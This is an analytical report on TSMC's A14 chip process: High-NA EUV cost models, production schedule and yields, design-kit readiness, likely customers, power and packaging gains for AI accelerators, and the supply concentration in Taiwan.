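Independent analysts disagree about the cost of High-NA EUV, mostly for patterns that standard EUV can print in two exposures. In *Intel's 14A Magic Bullet*, Patel and Koch (2024) calculated that one High-NA exposure costs more than two standard ones, mainly because High-NA exposures are slow. Finer lines need a higher dose of light, so the machine must spend longer on each part of the wafer, and it depreciates by more than $150,000 a day.

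They thought Intel might solve this with directed self-assembly, in which a special coating arranges itself into even lines along a rough printed guide that needs at most half the light. But the technique had been in research for over a decade, and in 2025 Intel based its public case on the number of process steps.

In a later estimate that drew on work by IBM, SemiAnalysis put the cost of one High-NA exposure at about 2.5 times that of a standard one. Cutress reports that the firm concluded double exposure on standard machines is still cheaper. By its analysis, High-NA becomes cheaper when a pattern needs three or more masks, which will happen for most layers around 2030. However, SemiWiki published a simulation in which a single High-NA exposure was just over 10% cheaper than a double exposure on a standard machine.

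A simple model shows how both results are possible. Each exposure also requires other work, such as coating, etching and cleaning. If that work costs x times as much as a standard exposure, one High-NA pass costs the equivalent of 2.5 + x standard exposures, and two standard passes cost 2 + 2x. The two are equal when x is 0.5, and below that, double exposure is cheaper. If x is 0.9, High-NA costs 3.4 against 3.8, a saving of just over 10%. Three standard passes cost 3 + 3x, which is more than High-NA at any value of x.

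So Intel and TSMC could both be right about their own processes. In Intel's example, High-NA replaces three exposures and is the better choice even on SemiAnalysis's less favourable figures. TSMC's choice makes sense if A14 rarely needs more than two exposures per layer, which would fit Zhang's remark about similar complexity. TSMC has not disclosed the number of exposures for each of A14's critical layers, which would settle the question.

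TSMC (2026) announced in September that it intends to use High-NA machines in volume production from 2030, and that it expects more layers to need them as transistors become more complex. Van Gerven (2026), in *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*, called this a major shift after the company had played down the technology for years. The plan is consistent with Zhang's April statement, which covered only the years through 2029, and the 2030 date is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of when High-NA will become cost-effective.

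TSMC has not named the first process that will use High-NA EUV, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* suggests it will be A10 or A11. TSMC will begin with today's 6-inch masks and is working with ASML on 12-inch masks, which would remove the need to join two half-size exposures. The two companies plan a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and production by 2033.

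## When will A14 arrive, and what could it change for AI accelerators?

TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028, and test results so far fit that schedule or a slightly earlier one. For AI accelerators, the main benefit will be lower power. An accelerator built on A14 instead of N2 could do perhaps 10–30% more work with the same electricity, depending on how much of its power goes to logic. Over the same years, larger packages will increase the number of transistors per accelerator by much more.

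### The schedule

TSMC has kept its 2028 target for A14 since it announced the process. On the October 2026 earnings call, Wei said that the company had begun preparing factory capacity for A14 and that risk production was on track for 2027, as 张 reported. More precise dates come from the Munich forum in November: the second half of 2027 for risk production and the second half of 2028 for volume production.

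Some observers expect A14 sooner. *預估台積電A14於1H28量產 同年產能為英特爾14A 7.5倍以上* (2026), a forecast by the research arm of the Taiwanese trade publisher DIGITIMES, puts the start of volume production in the first half of 2028, based on construction progress at the plants and information from suppliers. Jin (2026) had already reported in July, in *TSMC ускоряет гонку за 1,4 нм*, that construction of a new plant was ahead of schedule and that production could start by mid-2028.

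Press reports disagree about "pilot production", mostly because they use the term for different things. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 1.4nm Process Is Seeing Zero Progression Roadblocks*, expected it in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest, which matches TSMC's date for risk production. Two months later, in September, TweakTown's *TSMC reportedly begins pilot production of 1.4nm chips on A14 node* (2026) said it had started. TSMC must have been running A14 wafers by April 2026, when it published results from them. The September report therefore probably concerns TSMC's own test wafers, and doesn't mean the schedule moved up by a year.

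### What the test chips show

TSMC tracks a new process by its transistors' performance relative to the target for the finished process, and by the yield of a test chip holding 256 megabits of SRAM. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* gives both measures for A14 and for N2 during its development. The third column below counts the months to volume production, based on N2's actual start in the fourth quarter of 2025 and an A14 start in the second half of 2028.

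| Process | Date of result | Months before volume production | Transistor performance, share of target | SRAM yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | April 2023 | 30–32 | over 80% | over 50% |
| N2 | April 2024 | 18–20 | over 90% | over 80% |
| A14 | April 2026 | 27–32 | over 85% | over 80% |
| A14 | July 2026 | 24–29 | close to 90% | close to 90% |

A14 had a much higher yield and slightly better transistor performance than N2 did at a similar point before production. Tom's Hardware attributes part of this to the experience TSMC's engineers gained with nanosheet transistors on N2.

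The size of the lead depends on which production date is right. A14's results from July 2026 are close to N2's from April 2024, when N2 was about a year and a half from volume production. If A14 improves at the pace N2 did, it would be ready around the start of 2028, which would fit DIGITIMES's forecast. If TSMC keeps to the second half of the year, it could use the extra six months or more to improve yields before production starts. Early production would also require customers to have finished their designs.

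### Why SRAM yield is not processor yield

An SRAM test chip is useful because it repeats the same cell hundreds of millions of times. Engineers can find which cells failed and trace the cause, and a high yield indicates that defects are fairly rare and the process is uniform across the wafer. But at the memory densities TSMC has reported or promised, the test chip's 256 megabits take up only about 6 mm², while a phone processor is around 100 mm² and a large AI chip about 800 mm².

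If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a chip, a process that makes 90% of 6 mm² chips correctly would make only about 17% of 100 mm² chips correctly (0.9¹⁷, since they have about 17 times the area). Almost no 800 mm² chips would work. This is a rough estimate, because logic is less tightly packed than SRAM and may tolerate some defects that would ruin a memory cell. But it shows why TSMC still needs two years of improvement after reaching nearly 90%.

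Real products also differ from the test chip in other ways. Designers can add spare rows to a memory to replace faulty ones, but a defect in ordinary logic may disable the whole chip. Processors also contain many kinds of circuit and long signal paths that an SRAM array doesn't test. A chip with no defects can still be unsellable because it runs too slowly or leaks too much current. Engineers call the share of chips that meet such limits the parametric yield. In July, A14's transistors were at close to 90% of their target performance, so TSMC still had work to do on parametric yield.

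Chip size also affects who can use a new process first. If 80% of 100 mm² phone chips work, the same defect rate would leave about 17% (0.8⁸) of 800 mm² AI chips free of defects. AI chip companies can still use many of the others by building in spare cores and turning off the faulty ones. But they have more reason than phone makers to wait until yields improve.

### The design kit

Customers can start serious design work on A14 products with version 0.9 of the process design kit, which TSMC presented in Munich on 24 November 2026. According to Design & Reuse's *TSMC opens its 1.4nm A14 node to chip designs*, the industry considers version 0.9 stable enough for designers to trust its power and performance targets. A customer who starts then has 7 to 13 months before risk production, under TSMC's plan.

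The kit is of little use without software that can handle A14's new cells. TSMC certifies the tools of three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. 黃 reports that by 1 October, Synopsys had passed in all 13 categories, Cadence in 12 and Siemens in 5. TSMC has also verified complete design flows from Synopsys and Cadence, which take a design from its description to a finished layout. Both companies used Arm's Cortex-A725, a processor core for phones, as the test design. That is good evidence that A14 is ready for phone-chip design, but a phone core tests little of what makes a large accelerator difficult, such as supplying very high currents.

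Some customers started before this version. In July, Wei told investors that customers' tape-outs, in which a company sends a layout to the factory, were already under way and ahead of schedule. The early ones were probably test chips designed with earlier versions of the kit, because completing a commercial processor on rules that could still change would be a large risk.

### Who will use A14

By late November, TSMC had not named the first customers working with the design kit, according to *TSMC Opens Its 1.4nm A14 Chip Node for Design* (Faisal, 2026). Public information about A14's customers comes from forecasts, unconfirmed reports and TSMC's general remarks about demand.

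Apple is the most likely early customer. DIGITIMES expects it to be among the first, and *Apple's reported 1.4nm roadmap signals prolonged race for advanced-node capacity* (Liu, 2026) describes a report that Apple was considering using a 1.4nm-class process for its best phone chips as early as 2028. Apple has not announced such a chip.

An A14 iPhone would be difficult to launch in 2028 on TSMC's own schedule. Apple normally launches its main phones in September and needs millions of processors beforehand. TSMC began volume production of N3 in the fourth quarter of 2022, and the first iPhones with N3 chips went on sale in September 2023. If A14 production starts late in 2028, the first iPhones with A14 chips would arrive in autumn 2029 on the same timing. A 2028 launch would probably need production to start in the first half of that year, as DIGITIMES expects.

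In July, Wei reported interest from AI companies but named no company or chip. In October, he said that more customers were taking part in A14's development than in N2's at the same stage, and that he expected A14 to become a larger node than N2. But customers can take part in development without placing an order, and an AI company might be evaluating A14 against A16 and A12, TSMC's backside-power processes for data-center chips.

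Even if an AI company chooses A14, its accelerators will probably not ship in large numbers in 2028. N2 brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue three quarters after volume production began. A14 would reach that share in 2029 if it followed a similar path. Phone chips may also use much of the early output.

### How much more logic fits into an accelerator

The area of an accelerator's chips and the power it can draw limit how much logic it can hold. A14 relaxes both limits, but by different amounts.

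At the same clock speed, A14 logic should use 25–30% less power than the same logic on N2. The same power could therefore run 1.33 to 1.43 times as much logic (1 ÷ 0.75 to 1 ÷ 0.70), but a chip of the same area would fit only about 1.2 times as much. That chip would use 84–90% of the original power (1.2 × 0.70 to 1.2 × 0.75), and its designers could use the rest to raise the clock speed. To use the whole saving for more logic instead, they would need 11–19% more silicon.

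These figures apply only to the logic. An accelerator also has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor, and constantly exchanges data with other accelerators. A14 doesn't reduce the power that HBM's memory chips use, and it improves ordinary logic more than the circuits that drive long links. The whole accelerator therefore gains less than its logic.

Suppose an accelerator draws 1,000 W, with 600 W going to logic and 400 W to memory and links. On A14, the logic would need 420–450 W for the same work, reducing the total by 15–18%, to 820–850 W. If the designer then scaled everything up until the accelerator drew 1,000 W again, it could do 1.18 to 1.22 times as much work.

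The general formula is 1 ÷ (1 − s × r), where s is the share of power that goes to logic and r is the reduction in logic power. The share varies with the chip and its workload, so the table gives results for several values of s.

| Logic's share of total power | Work in the same power budget |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33–1.43 times |
| 80% | 1.25–1.32 times |
| 60% | 1.18–1.22 times |
| 40% | 1.11–1.14 times |

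A designer could also leave memory and links as they are and use all the power saved to add logic. In the 1,000 W example, the accelerator would then have 1.33 to 1.43 times as much logic, but each unit of logic would get 25–30% less data per second from memory. The extra logic would help with calculations that reuse the same data many times, but it would do little for generating text with a large language model, where the processor often has to wait for memory.

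The calculation assumes that a full-size accelerator would meet TSMC's targets, which the company has not shown. Without backside power, voltage loss in the wiring could reduce the gain. TSMC is also working on this problem in the package. Nenni reports that the company has made capacitors with more than ten times the previous capacity per unit area. They store charge close to the chip, which reduces brief voltage dips.

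### What packaging adds

A large accelerator consists of several chips in one package. TSMC's main technology for this is CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), which places processors and HBM side by side on a shared base that connects them. TSMC measures the size of these packages in reticles, each equal to the 858 mm² field of a standard EUV machine.

TSMC now produces packages with an area of 5.5 reticles, about 4,700 mm², and plans 14-reticle packages, about 12,000 mm², for 2028. TSMC announced in April 2026 that the larger version will hold around ten large processor chips and 20 HBM stacks. Packages will grow about 2.5-fold by 2028, when A14 arrives, while A14 makes the chips inside them 1.2 times as dense. The company plans still larger packages for 2029, including a 40-reticle version that takes up much of a wafer.

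Nenni also reports that TSMC expects the number of transistors in a CoWoS package to increase 48-fold between 2024 and 2029. TSMC expects this to come from larger packages, more chips in each package and newer processes such as A14. The leading accelerators of 2024 used 5nm-class chips, and moving from those to N3, then N2, then A14 multiplies density by roughly 1.3, 1.15 and 1.2, or 1.8 in total. The remaining factor of about 27 has to come from more silicon in each package, side by side or stacked. Without A14's contribution, the increase would still be about 40-fold.

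A14 matters more than this comparison suggests, because a package with more chips also needs more electricity. Filling 14 reticles instead of 5.5 with the same chips raises power about 2.5-fold. Packaging chips together saves energy when they exchange data, since the connections are shorter, but it doesn't reduce the energy used for calculations inside each chip. A data center with a fixed electricity supply can run fewer of the larger packages, so much of the apparent gain disappears. A better process reduces the energy needed for each calculation, so the same data center can do more computing.

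Memory may limit the benefit of these transistors. TSMC expects the total HBM bandwidth in a package to grow 34-fold over the same five years. If both projections hold, each unit of bandwidth will have to supply 1.4 times as many transistors as in 2024.

### Stacking A14 chips

TSMC can also stack chips, using a technology it calls SoIC (System on Integrated Chips). It plans to offer A14-on-A14 stacks in 2029, a year after A14 itself. These will have 1.8 times as many connections per unit area between the two chips as N2-on-N2 stacks.

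The abstract of the paper for the December 2026 IEDM conference gives a spacing of 4.5 micrometres between connections, according to 권. The number of connections per area is inversely proportional to the square of the spacing, so the 1.8-fold increase over N2 implies that N2's spacing is about 6 micrometres (4.5 × √1.8). At 4.5 micrometres, each square millimetre has room for nearly 50,000 connections. Designers could use them to put a large cache directly above or below the processor, so that data travels a fraction of a millimetre instead of several millimetres across the chip.

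The difficulty with stacking is heat, because two layers of logic give off heat over the area of one. An A14 chip filled with logic and running at N2's clock speed uses 84–90% as much power per area as an N2 chip, so two stacked A14 chips produce 1.7 to 1.8 times as much heat as one N2 chip of the same area. Nenni reports that TSMC has reduced the thermal resistance of its packages by up to 40%, through better materials and by spreading heat away from hot spots. In the best case, that would keep the temperature rise about the same as for the single N2 chip. This estimate leaves out the extra barrier that the lower chip's heat must cross, so designers may prefer to pair a hot processor with a cooler layer of memory.

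### Where TSMC will make A14

The first A14 chips will almost certainly come from Taiwan. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC reserves land there to expand its newest process quickly, because the factories have to work closely with the company's researchers.

HardverFokusz.hu's *A TSMC megkezdte az 1,4 nm-es chipek tesztelését* (2026) places A14's trial work at the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters, and at Fab 25 in the Central Taiwan Science Park, near Taichung. This is a brief report by a small Hungarian site, so these locations are less certain than the fact that the work is in Taiwan. TSMC is building 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, but it did not say in its July or October summaries how many will make A14.

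A14 may eventually reach the United States. In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, partly to build factories for "2-nanometer and below" processes. Wei gave no timetable, saying it would depend on the market. TSMC is also considering sites in Texas. N3 will start production in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years after it did in Taiwan. With the same delay, A14 would reach Arizona around 2033, although the new investment could shorten the wait.

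Customers will have few alternatives to TSMC. DIGITIMES forecasts that TSMC's capacity for A14 in 2028 will be at least 7.5 times Intel's capacity for 14A. Samsung, the other maker of leading-edge chips, doesn't plan to introduce its 1.4nm-class process until 2029. The ratio between TSMC and Intel could change quickly, because both will still be expanding production in 2028 and Intel will start from a small base. The supply available to customers may also not match that ratio, since yields may differ and Intel will presumably use some of its wafers for its own processors.

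This concentration gives TSMC a strong position in negotiating prices and access. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain thought TSMC was asserting that power more openly in its October earnings call. Wei had told investors in April that TSMC doesn't favor some customers over others when capacity is tight. But a customer that dislikes TSMC's terms can't easily move a finished design to Intel or Samsung.

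The concentration of TSMC's plants in Taiwan is a separate risk that no contract can remove, because an earthquake, a blockade or an energy shortage could stop several of them at once. On the April call, with conflict in the Middle East threatening fuel supplies, TSMC told investors that it expected no near-term disruption and that Taiwan's government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May.

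TSMC's foreign plants would only partly replace A14 in such a crisis. The most advanced process TSMC has scheduled for volume production in Arizona and Japan by 2028 is N3, two generations older. TSMC targets a power saving of 25–30% with each generation, so N3 logic would need about 1.8 to 2 times as much power as A14 logic for the same work. Those plants also couldn't replace the volume of chips lost in Taiwan, where a stoppage would halt N2 and most N3 production along with A14.
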